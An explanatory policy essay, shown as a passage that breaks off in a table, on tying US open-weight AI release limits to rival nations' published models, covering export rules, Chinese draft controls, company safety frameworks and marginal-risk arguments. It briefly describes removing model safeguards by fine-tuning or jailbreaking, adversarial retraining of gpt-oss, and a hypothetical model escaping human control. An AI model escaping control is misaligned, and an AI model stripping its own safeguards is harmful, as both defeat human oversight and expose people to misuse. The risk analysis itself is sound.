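# Tying AI Release Limits to What Rival Nations Have Already Published

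## What would it mean to tie AI release limits to rivals' published models?

An indexed limit on AI releases caps the capability of the models a developer may publish, based on the capability of a rival nation's published models. The cap rises as the rival's models improve. On 13 July 2026, the Washington Post reported that US officials and AI industry groups were discussing a rule of this kind. It would ease the release of American open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, up to the capability of the leading Chinese open models. The idea has a precedent in US export law, which for decades allowed officials to lift a control on a product when buyers could get a comparable one abroad.

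No text of such a rule has appeared in public. It is unclear who would measure the American and Chinese models, which tests they would use and how often the limit would change. It is also unclear what would happen to an American model that scored above the Chinese level, and the reported idea could become several quite different rules depending on the answer.

Little has come of it since. The day after the Post's story, a senior White House official spoke of "plenty of ongoing work" beyond the executive order on AI that President Trump had signed in June, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). The voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models that officials previewed in August left out open models, although *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were still considering whether to add them. The government had yet to publish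 the framework in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), so outsiders know its contents only from people who attended the briefings.

The July idea was to ease limits on release, but the United States had no general limit on publishing weights when the talks took place. Two years before the talks, the Biden White House had chosen to monitor open models without restricting them, according to Fortune (2024), and the August exemption changed little. An index would have an effect only if officials made open models subject to a review or a licence.

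An index of this sort also governs only American releases. Whether Americans may use Chinese models is a separate question that was still under negotiation in August, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers also faced allegations of large-scale distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Some observers worried that the US government would respond by placing open-weight companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. By mid-October it had not done so over the distillation allegations, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones moved forward in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to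 give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill has much the same commercial aim as the index.

How much an indexed limit would restrain American developers depends on how far ahead they are. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote in late July that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba. (The article discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper that ran it.) That month, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, a figure Hedlin (2026) cites in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The two figures measure different gaps, since Chow compares Chinese models with American ones in general, while the Institute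 compares open models with closed ones on a single kind of skill. A limit at the Chinese level would barely restrain an American open developer if the lag were a few weeks, but if it were seven months, the limit could keep the developer from releasing its best models openly for more than half a year.

### Downloadable weights and hosted access

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus code that uses them to process text. Training sets the values of the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best-known models on servers they control. Users send requests to those servers and receive only the answers. The company can therefore keep logs, refuse requests, close accounts, correct a fault for every user at once, or shut the model off entirely. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* describes such models as closed.

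The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file itself. In an open letter with other companies, Microsoft (2026) defines open-weight models as those that people can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Some need specialised hardware, as Hedlin notes, while others fit on a personal device. Once the download finishes, the developer plays no part in running the model, so it does not see what users ask and cannot cut them off by closing an account.

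Nobody can recall published weights. Each copy is complete, so its owner can keep using and sharing it even if the developer deletes the original. Safeguards do not hold reliably either. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can get round this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose, or by jailbreaking, which means finding prompts that get past the refusals. The 32 companies and industry organisations behind the open letter, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They still opposed premature restrictions,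 arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

Under an indexed limit, overrating the reference model (the published rival model that sets the limit at a given time) is harder to undo than underrating it. If officials overrate it and an American company releases a model up to that inflated level, officials can correct the limit the following month, but the American weights stay in circulation. If they underrate it, the American company loses some time but can publish later.

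### Export controls, licences and foreign availability

An export control is a government rule against sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign recipients without a licence. A licensing office can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and it usually considers who the recipient is and how they plan to use the product.

The US government first applied export controls to an AI model, rather than to the chips that train one, in June 2026, according to Lawfare. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight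 Models*. It could comply only because both models were closed. A developer that has already posted its weights for public download has nothing to disable. If the weights are not yet public, requiring a licence for every foreign recipient would in practice stop the developer from publishing them, because it cannot screen the people who download them.

Foreign availability is the finding that buyers can get a comparable product from foreign sources in amounts that make a national export control ineffective. If buyers can get the product anyway, the control costs the domestic firm a sale without keeping the product from them. Officials decide whether this is the case under a legal test with several parts and record their decision in a determination. A positive determination can lead to decontrol, the removal of the licence requirement. A case from June seems to fit the argument. One day after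 the order to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under a permissive licence and advertised it as something any enterprise could download and run, Lawfare reported. The timing shows that a foreign supplier existed, since Z.ai cannot have built the model overnight, but not that GLM-5.2 could do what Mythos 5 could do, which a finding of foreign availability would also require. Quantity is hardly an issue with downloadable weights, because one upload can supply any number of users who have the hardware, so the finding would depend almost entirely on whether the models are comparable.

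### Marginal risk and absolute thresholds

The export argument concerns whether a control works. In debates about open models, people more often frame a similar idea in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If anyone can download a model that finds flaws in a company's network, a second model with the same skill adds less danger than if it had come first. How much less is an empirical question. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes an earlier official finding that it was "too difficult to conclude" whether open models posed more marginal risks than benefits.

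An absolute threshold limits release at a stated level of capability or danger, regardless of what others have released. A regulator might, for instance, bar companies from publishing any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument against exempting open models from federal review: companies should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish its weights. The argument doesn't specify what level is acceptable, but it bases the duty on the model's own risks, so a Chinese release would not remove it.

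### Four uses of an index

In a simplified example, everyone agrees on how to measure a model's dangerous capability as a single number. An American company has a model that scores 80 and wants to publish its weights. The strongest model that a rival nation has published scores 70. Experts have put the danger line, the point at which a freely available model could do serious harm, at 60. An absolute threshold at 60 would stop the American release, and it would have stopped the rival's release too if it had applied to the rival.

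An index can serve as a ceiling, which means the law forbids any release above the rival's level. If the rival's best published model scores 70, a company with a model that scores 80 must hold it back until a rival publishes one that scores at least 80. The ceiling doesn't necessarily permit releases below 70, where other rules may still apply.

A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects companies from liability or penalties, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. (That paper proposes something different, antitrust relief for AI companies that commit to scheduled open releases, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.) Under an indexed safe harbour, a company may publish a model at or below 70 without review. The model at 80 falls outside the protection, but the law does not forbid its release. It goes to reviewers, who may approve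 it.

With a trigger, the limit stays at a fixed level, say 60, and the rival's release at 70 requires officials to review the limit. They may raise it to 70, raise it part of the way or leave it alone. Much depends on the procedure, especially whether officials face a deadline and what happens if they miss it. If the limit lapses when they miss the deadline, the trigger can end up looser than a ceiling.

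Finally, the rival's level can be one factor among several. Reviewers judge each release on its own facts and treat a published model at 70 as evidence about marginal risk, alongside the strength of the safeguards, the expected benefits and any other factors the rule lists. This version is the hardest for a company to predict, but it is the only one of the four that lets reviewers consider in every case whether a second dangerous model might still do some harm.

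The table applies each rule to the model at 80 and to a smaller American model at 65, which is above the danger line but below the rival's level.

| Rule | May the company publish at 80? | May it publish at 65? | If a rival then publishes at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold at 60 | No | No | Nothing changes |
| Ceiling | No | Yes, unless another rule forbids it | The ceiling no longer stops the model at 80 |
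| Safe harbour | Only after review | Yes, without review | The model at 80 needs no review |
| Trigger, with a fixed limit of 60 | Not unless officials raise the limit to 80 | Not unless officials raise it to 65 | Officials must reconsider again |
| One factor among several | Reviewers decide | Reviewers decide, with a stronger case for release | The case for the model at 80 improves |

The absolute threshold keeps the model at 65 private. The safe harbour allows its release without examination, even though it is assumed to be dangerous, because a more dangerous model is already in circulation. People who think a matching release adds no risk will find this sensible, but those who think a second model brings new users, better tools or easier modification will see it as the scheme's main defect.

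However, an index is looser than an absolute threshold only while the rival's best published model is past the danger line. If that model is at 50 and the danger line is still at 60, a ceiling blocks an American model at 55 that the absolute threshold would allow. The company then has to wait for a foreign competitor to publish a model at least as capable before it can release one that the experts consider safe. Under a safe harbour, the same model goes to review, which takes time but may end in approval.

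The idea the Post reported is closest to a safe harbour, because it would ease the release of models up to the Chinese level and, as described, would not ban those above it. A ceiling at the same level would be a much larger step for the US government, because it would prohibit American companies from publishing models that they could publish under the August exemption without even a voluntary review.

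## Which AI rules and company policies already depend on what others have released?

The United States wrote a relative limit on AI models into its export rules in January 2025, eighteen months before the talks about an index. The limit is a short note in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, published the rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but one new entry on the list of controlled items, 4E091, concerned model weights.

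Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the Bureau knew of no open-weight model whose training had taken more than 10^26 of them. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. The Bureau would normally approve applications for 18 friendly countries and refuse them for the rest. The rule also covered foreign developers who had trained their models on chips made with American technology. It placed no new restrictions on apps and programming interfaces, so customers abroad could still use the models through them.

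The Bureau treated computation as a reasonable proxy for capability. It said it had set the number no lower because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them "would be ineffective". The Bureau therefore relied on the argument from foreign availability even for the fixed part of the limit.

### The two exclusions in entry 4E091

Under Note 1, entry 4E091 "does not control the 'parameters'" of a model once they "have been 'published'", which in export law means roughly that the public can get them and pass them on freely. Posting weights for anyone to download is enough. Oddly, a company with a closed model above the threshold needed a licence to give a copy to one Polish firm, and would probably not get it, but could publish the same weights to the whole world without one.

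The Bureau defended the exemption for open models by arguing that the best open models were then weaker than the best closed ones, and that for now the benefits of open release to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It promised to keep monitoring those risks, so the exemption depended on how far open developers had advanced.

Note 2 tied the limit to published models. It exempted a closed model from the licence requirement if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best open model. That meant "the most advanced artificial intelligence model that has been 'published'", and officials were to compare capability "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Suppose the most efficient published methods would need 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model as good as the best open one. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then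 need no licence, even though it was over the fixed threshold. If someone published a better model that would take 5 × 10^26 operations to match, the limit would rise again. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described the scale as floating upwards.

The figure could hardly fall, because Note 2 provided that it "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", even though better training methods tend to reduce the computation needed to match a given model. The Bureau wanted exporters to be certain that a model exempt one month would still be exempt the next.

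The preamble and the legal text do not quite match on what was being compared. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the exempt models as those "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", with the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy deciding which were less powerful. Under Note 2, though, benchmarks are used only to pick the open model and work out how much training computation would match it. The closed model is judged solely on its training computation. The Bureau observed that closed developers had private methods that got more capability from the same computation, so a closed model could use less computation than the limit and still be more capable than any published model. The note would have allowed its weights to be exported without a licence, while still requiring one for a badly trained model that used more computation than the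 limit but was less capable.

To apply Note 2, an exporter could ask the Bureau to classify the model or classify it itself. If it classified the model itself, it could rely on guidance from the Bureau or on technical opinions from the Institute and the Energy Department, if any had been published. ArentFox Schiff suggested that readers who dreaded doing the comparison themselves ask the Bureau.

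What others had published also affected how much computation a developer had to count. Developers often train a model on text that another model has written. If such text from a single model made up more than ten percent of the training, and nobody had published it, the developer had to add the computation used to generate it. If the weights of the model that wrote the text were closed, the developer also had to add the computation used to train that model. A developer therefore had much less computation to count when it trained on text from an open model than from a closed one.

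The Bureau's reason for Note 2 was that anyone with bad intentions could download the best open model, and so would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a weaker closed one. The reasoning behind the July 2026 proposal is similar, but that proposal concerns open release, which Note 2 left alone while easing the export of closed models. Note 2 also counted published models from any country, so a release by Meta could have raised the limit for OpenAI with no foreign rival involved.

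In the terms used above, Note 2 was a safe harbour. It probably exempted no additional models on the day it took effect, because the fixed threshold already exempted closed models trained with less than 10^26 operations, and the best open model had apparently taken less than that. It had no later effect because on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

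Commerce still has a policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, but it has not completed the repeal. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the blanket instruction not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury said the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. In August 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still referred to entry 4E091, the indexed limit on model weights.

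### The American measures of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which addresses catastrophic risks from AI, on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive appears to have rested on an absolute judgement about capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives its reported cause as a class of capability that Anthropic had described in a preview model, which found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own. Nothing in that account suggests that officials asked whether a foreign model could do the same.

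Such a comparison might have changed the order's terms, or at least its timing. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out that the directive came after Anthropic had released the models, and doubted that Mythos would stay unique for long. If the firm was right, each comparable model that appeared would weaken the case for a licence requirement, but the directive had no reported mechanism for detecting this. Commerce did reverse course, and by November Anthropic had put a successor, Fable 5.2, on general release. That reversal was at Commerce's discretion, whereas under an index a company could point to a published foreign model and claim the right to have the restriction lifted.

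The voluntary framework that followed from the executive order contains a vague comparison. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it would focus on American developers' top-tier products. Other accounts describe the test as state-of-the-art cyber capability. The exact wording matters a good deal, but it is unknown because the text is unpublished.

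"State of the art" means at or near the best that exists, so the models it covers change as the best improves. Suppose a company always trails the leader by six months. In June, officials want to examine the leader's new model because of what it can do to computer networks. In December, the slower company has a model that can do the same things, but it is no longer state of the art because the leader has moved on. Under a literal reading, the test would never cover the slower company, even though its December model has the abilities that made a review seem necessary in June.

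The AI Diffusion Rule had a better justification for letting limits rise than a state-of-the-art test does. The limit in its Note 2 could rise only when someone published model weights, which anyone can download. The limit in a state-of-the-art test can rise when a company builds a stronger closed model, which doesn't help an attacker as long as the company controls access to it. The older model then becomes exempt from review even though no equivalent is freely available, which the argument about marginal risk does not justify.

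The framework's exemption for open models is easier to reconcile with the test, because those models have trailed in cyber capability. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment in July of Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot AI. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a component of a web browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models averaged about twenty. That is a wide relative gap. But Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts. In March, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that no public model could finish an exercise of that type from end to end. The exercises may have differed in difficulty, but an open model seems to have done something that was beyond the state of the art four months earlier, and a test that compares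 open models only with the current leaders would not detect that progress.

### China's draft controls

Chinese officials have also proposed a relative test. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, 14 to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Of the 40, 23 concern AI.

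The core technology of a large model would become restricted if the model met any one of three conditions, which 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out in a Chinese magazine article:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in entry 4E091;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a world-leading level, meaning that it ranks in the global top ten.

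A model would also be restricted if it was trained on what Chinese law classes as "important data", and it could not be exported at all if it was trained on "core data".

The ranking condition is relative, but unlike the American index, it can only add models to those caught by the fixed limits. Under Note 2, progress by others could free a model that the fixed threshold had caught. In the Chinese draft, meeting any one condition is enough, so a model that drops out of the top ten stays restricted if it exceeds the limit for computation or parameters. The ranking seems designed to catch efficient models, which reach the front with less computation and fewer parameters than the fixed limits assume. 荣's example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks among the top ten but has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few to meet the parameter test.

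The condition, as 荣 reports it, also relies on a ranking without specifying a benchmark or who would compile the ranking. A model in ninth place on one leaderboard may be in fourteenth on another. An unchanged model could also leave the restricted list because foreign developers have released several stronger ones.

Most of this was still a proposal when the ministries announced it, and they took public comments until 15 November. One part applied immediately, according to the text published by 商务部 (2026), China's commerce ministry. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register before they export any of the listed technologies, and report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Registration covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and takeovers by foreign owners, including deals already under way. Exporters only have to report these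 deals for now, because the licence requirement will begin with the final catalogue.

The controls are much lighter for open models. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. For future open releases, a ministry spokesperson quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) promised automatic licences and other conveniences, so that exporters could in most cases proceed once they had filed. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) reports the same distinction between past and future releases.

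Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 荣. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt from the controls because their weights are already public. So is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download under a permissive licence. ERNIE 5.0 is closed and therefore not exempt, but Baidu could still serve it to foreign customers over the internet, because the ministry does not count access through an app or a programming interface as a technology export. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would count as one.

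Both governments have exempted weights that are already public, but they treat the act of publishing differently. An American developer could publish under the Diffusion Rule without telling anyone, while a Chinese developer of a restricted model would have to file for a licence before its first open release, even if approval were nearly certain. That filing requirement gives Beijing a chance to slow or stop the releases on which an indexed American limit would depend.

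### Competitor clauses in company policies

The large American developers have written frameworks that commit them to certain safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of danger. But several of these frameworks also allow the developer to depart from these commitments if a competitor is less careful.

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to lower its own requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer built or released a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition might be demanding if the competitor's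 model were closed, but a model with published weights has few safeguards that users cannot remove, so almost any protection on a hosted OpenAI model would be stronger.

Anthropic put a similar provision in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It said it might lower its protections if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, reasoning that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. In that case, it committed to acknowledging the overall danger and pressing the US government for regulation. In February 2026, the company reorganised the policy to separate the measures it would take whatever its competitors did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

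The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that safeguards might work for society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones, and that the company's own adoption might depend on whether they did. A general lack of effort in the industry would be enough to invoke this condition, even without a particular release by a competitor.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 put a model at the most serious level of risk if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. A model that only matched what people could already download would not meet that test. Each dangerous release by another company would therefore have raised the level at which Meta had to stop. Meta needed no separate escape clause, and would not have had to announce an exception or explain itself.

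Like the trigger described earlier, the clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic let a competitor's conduct prompt a decision without determining the outcome. A serious weakness is that the company making the decision also gains from a looser limit. None of these clauses depends on nationality, so a careless American competitor could trigger them just as a Chinese one could.

OpenAI provides the fullest public example of a developer basing a release decision on comparison with what others have released. In August 2025, it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Because outsiders could retrain the models, testing only the released versions would have revealed little about the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as a well-funded attacker would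 and tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat, with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

They then found that the retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. The retrained model did slightly better than open models, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, on some biology tests, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. The researchers wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

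The open models in the second comparison were Chinese, so OpenAI was in effect checking its release against the same developers that the July 2026 proposal would use. Its test was also stricter than a comparison of published scores, because OpenAI had retrained its own model for harmful use but tested the Chinese models mostly as released. If it had retrained those too, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss's small lead in biology might have disappeared.

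The study does not show how far a comparison with rivals can justify a release, because gpt-oss also passed the absolute test. OpenAI never had to decide whether to publish a model that had reached the High level when equally dangerous Chinese weights were already available. An indexed safe harbour would permit such a release in advance.

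## Does a rival's release make a matching release harmless?

A safe harbour would let an American company publish a dangerous model without review because a rival had already published one like it. That makes sense only if the second release adds little or no harm. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, argued in July 2026 that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Spelled out, the argument runs:

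1. The people a limit should stop can already get the rival's model.
2. The rival's model is at least as capable as the American one in every dangerous use.
3. An American equivalent would not make harm easier by bringing in new users, better tools or greater trust.
4. Withholding the American model therefore denies those people nothing and costs American industry business.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, took a similar view when it reviewed open models in 2024. According to its *Recommendations*, restrictions are most effective before a capability appears in any open model, because removing the capability entirely afterwards may be impossible.

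The argument also has a simple mathematical form. Let H(x) be the harm people could do when the best model available to them has capability x. A rival has published a model with capability r, and an American company wants to publish one with capability c. The best available capability then becomes the larger of c and r, so the release adds:

H(max(c, r)) − H(r)

If c is at or below r, the larger number is r and the added harm is zero. For example, if a Chinese model is at 70 and an American one is at 65, releasing the American model adds H(70) − H(70) = 0. Releasing an American model at 80 would add H(80) − H(70), which could be trivial or enormous depending on what people can do with the extra ten points.

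The formula makes three simplifications, each of which can be wrong. It treats capability as a single number, assumes that everyone who might do harm already uses the best model they can download, and counts only the best model, so a tenth model at level 70 adds nothing to the first nine.

### Who can run the rival's model

Anyone with an internet connection can download open weights, but running them may take expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, more memory than a personal computer has. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model would need about 60 gigabytes at the same compression. If an American company matched Kimi K3's capability in a model that size, the formula would put the added harm at zero, even though many people who couldn't run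 the Chinese model could run the American one.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the danger of misuse from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because these models take so much computing power and skill to run and modify. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, produced the framework together.

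The reply is that these barriers don't last. People can rent computers from cloud providers. As Tse and colleagues acknowledge, a professional team can also strip out a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which low-skilled users can then download. The objection is therefore strongest when the American model is much smaller or cheaper to run than the Chinese one, and weaker when the two are about the same size.

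Access to the Chinese model also depends partly on choices that Americans can influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting platforms can take down a published model. Determined people will still find copies, but a takedown is a significant barrier to casual misuse. If American platforms took down a dangerous Chinese model, withholding its American equivalent would then make those capabilities harder for casual users to get.

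### Equal scores and unequal dangers

Two models with similar overall scores can be dangerous in different ways. Suppose a Chinese model scores 80 in cyberattack skills and 50 in biology, for an average of 65, while an American model scores 60 and 65, for an average of 62.5. If officials compare averages, the American model is below the limit, even though its release would raise the best available biology score from 50 to 65, past a danger line at 60. The argument that a matching release is harmless requires a match in every dangerous use, so a rule based on it would have to compare models one danger at a time.

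Models from rival nations sometimes match closely, as in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss. On a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 scored about the same, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But a match in biology doesn't show that the models match in hacking or any other dangerous area, and the leading models were much weaker when these tests were run than they are now.

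Two models that are equally capable before retraining may also respond differently to the same retraining. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open model, as OpenAI judged gpt-oss, by what a well-resourced group could turn it into.

Two models with the same score on an index of general ability can pose different risks because of their safeguards. Models whose developers filtered hazardous material out of the training data resist harmful retraining far better than models that received safeguards afterwards, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite. If only the American company had filtered its data, its model would be less dangerous than a Chinese model with the same score. If only the Chinese company had filtered out hazardous biology material, the American model could give attackers something new.

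### What a second model adds

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, examines when a company could weaken its safeguards to match a competitor's without raising the total risk of misuse. Bad actors would have to know about the competitor's model and be able to switch to it easily, and the two models together would have to be no more useful to them than either alone. The paper considers the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. It is about safeguards rather than published weights, but the same conditions apply to a matching open release.

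A would-be attacker may use the best-known model rather than the most dangerous one, so a release by a famous American company could reach people who had never heard of the equivalent Chinese model. OpenAI told NTIA that hackers linked to foreign states had used ChatGPT, a closed service, and NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* concluded that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones were available. But the closed models were also stronger at the time, so the hackers may simply have wanted the best tool. Now that leading Chinese models are well known, lack of awareness probably protects against amateurs much more than against professionals.

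Complementarity, where two models are more useful together than apart, is harder to dismiss. If one model is good at finding software flaws and another at writing code to exploit them, an attacker can use each for what it does best. In the cyber and biology example above, a group with both models would have scores of 80 and 65, a combination that neither model offers alone.

The harm from accidents depends on how many people use a model as well as on what it can do. Williams and colleagues cite accidents such as bad health advice and assistance with suicide, and expect the harm to rise as more people use models with weak safeguards. However, an American release might mostly draw users away from Chinese models. The number of people exposed would then stay about the same, and the harm would fall if the American model were safer.

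The formula works worst for the risk that a model escapes human control. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1 per cent chance of escaping. A second model could double the danger, even if it is no more capable than the first. If the chances are independent, the combined risk from n such models is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1.99 per cent for two models and about 9.6 per cent for ten. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, makes the same complaint using the example of a badly secured virus laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. A leak at another laboratory would not make this one safer.

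Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than closed release does. They also warn that if most applications rely on the same few open models, a flaw in one can cause failures in many places at once. By that reasoning, an American alternative could reduce some accident risks.

Nobody has measured these effects well enough to add them up. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a more basic uncertainty, which is how much more risk open models pose than closed ones. A matching release probably adds much less harm than the first one did, but for it to add none, all the conditions would have to hold at once.

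### Rival states and criminals

The argument is strongest when the aim is to keep a capability from the Chinese government, which knows about its own companies' models and has the engineers and computers to run them. It may also have access to stronger models that those companies haven't published. For this purpose, a limit based on published Chinese models is cautious, because it probably understates what the government already has.

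A matching release still carries some risk. NTIA warned in 2024 that foreign developers could learn from the design of American open models and save the cost of training their own. It noted that leading laboratories had already built models on the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2. Cheap access to American weights could also undercut US controls on advanced chips, which are meant to limit rivals' computing power. An American model that only equals the best Chinese one offers less of this help, but it may still offer some. If it reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computing power, its design could be very useful to a country short of chips. NTIA concluded that the marginal contribution of open models to foreign military research was unknown.

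Criminals and terrorists differ far more than states do in skill, money and knowledge of the available models. A well-funded ransomware gang may be nearly as well placed as a state, but someone working alone may depend on a model that is small, familiar and easy to set up. A second model could matter most to people like this. An index set by what Chinese companies have published is therefore a fairly good guide to what Beijing can do, but a poorer one for lone attackers.

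### When the rival's level is already too dangerous

The total risk can be unacceptable even if a matching release adds nothing to it. If H(70) means a serious risk of mass casualties, the formula still assigns zero added harm to each additional model at 70. It gives only the difference between releasing and not releasing, which doesn't show whether the risk is tolerable in either case.

Other industries seldom accept this kind of comparison. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure there, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

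However, an aviation regulator can ground the dangerous airline and a court can make all five mines pay, but the US government cannot recall a Chinese model that people around the world have downloaded. Where nobody can lower r, it is reasonable to ask what an American limit would achieve. Whatever the answer, the danger at level r would still call for a response, such as better cyber defences or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. An index could make that response less likely if officials took permission to release as a sign that the capability was safe.

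Companies can also reason this way about models that don't exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it thinks the others will. An index based only on published models avoids this problem, because an expected Chinese release doesn't raise the limit.

### How small increases add up

In practice, a rule would probably allow American models to slightly exceed the Chinese level, because tests are imprecise and a standard such as "comparable" allows a small lead. Each small lead may be harmless, but a series of them can add up to a large increase.

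Suppose the models now in circulation create a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophic attack. Officials allow any release that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth, and ten releases in a row each raise it by the full tenth.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 21% |
| 3 | 1.33% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 46% |
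| 5 | 1.61% | 61% |
| 6 | 1.77% | 77% |
| 7 | 1.95% | 95% |
| 8 | 2.14% | 114% |
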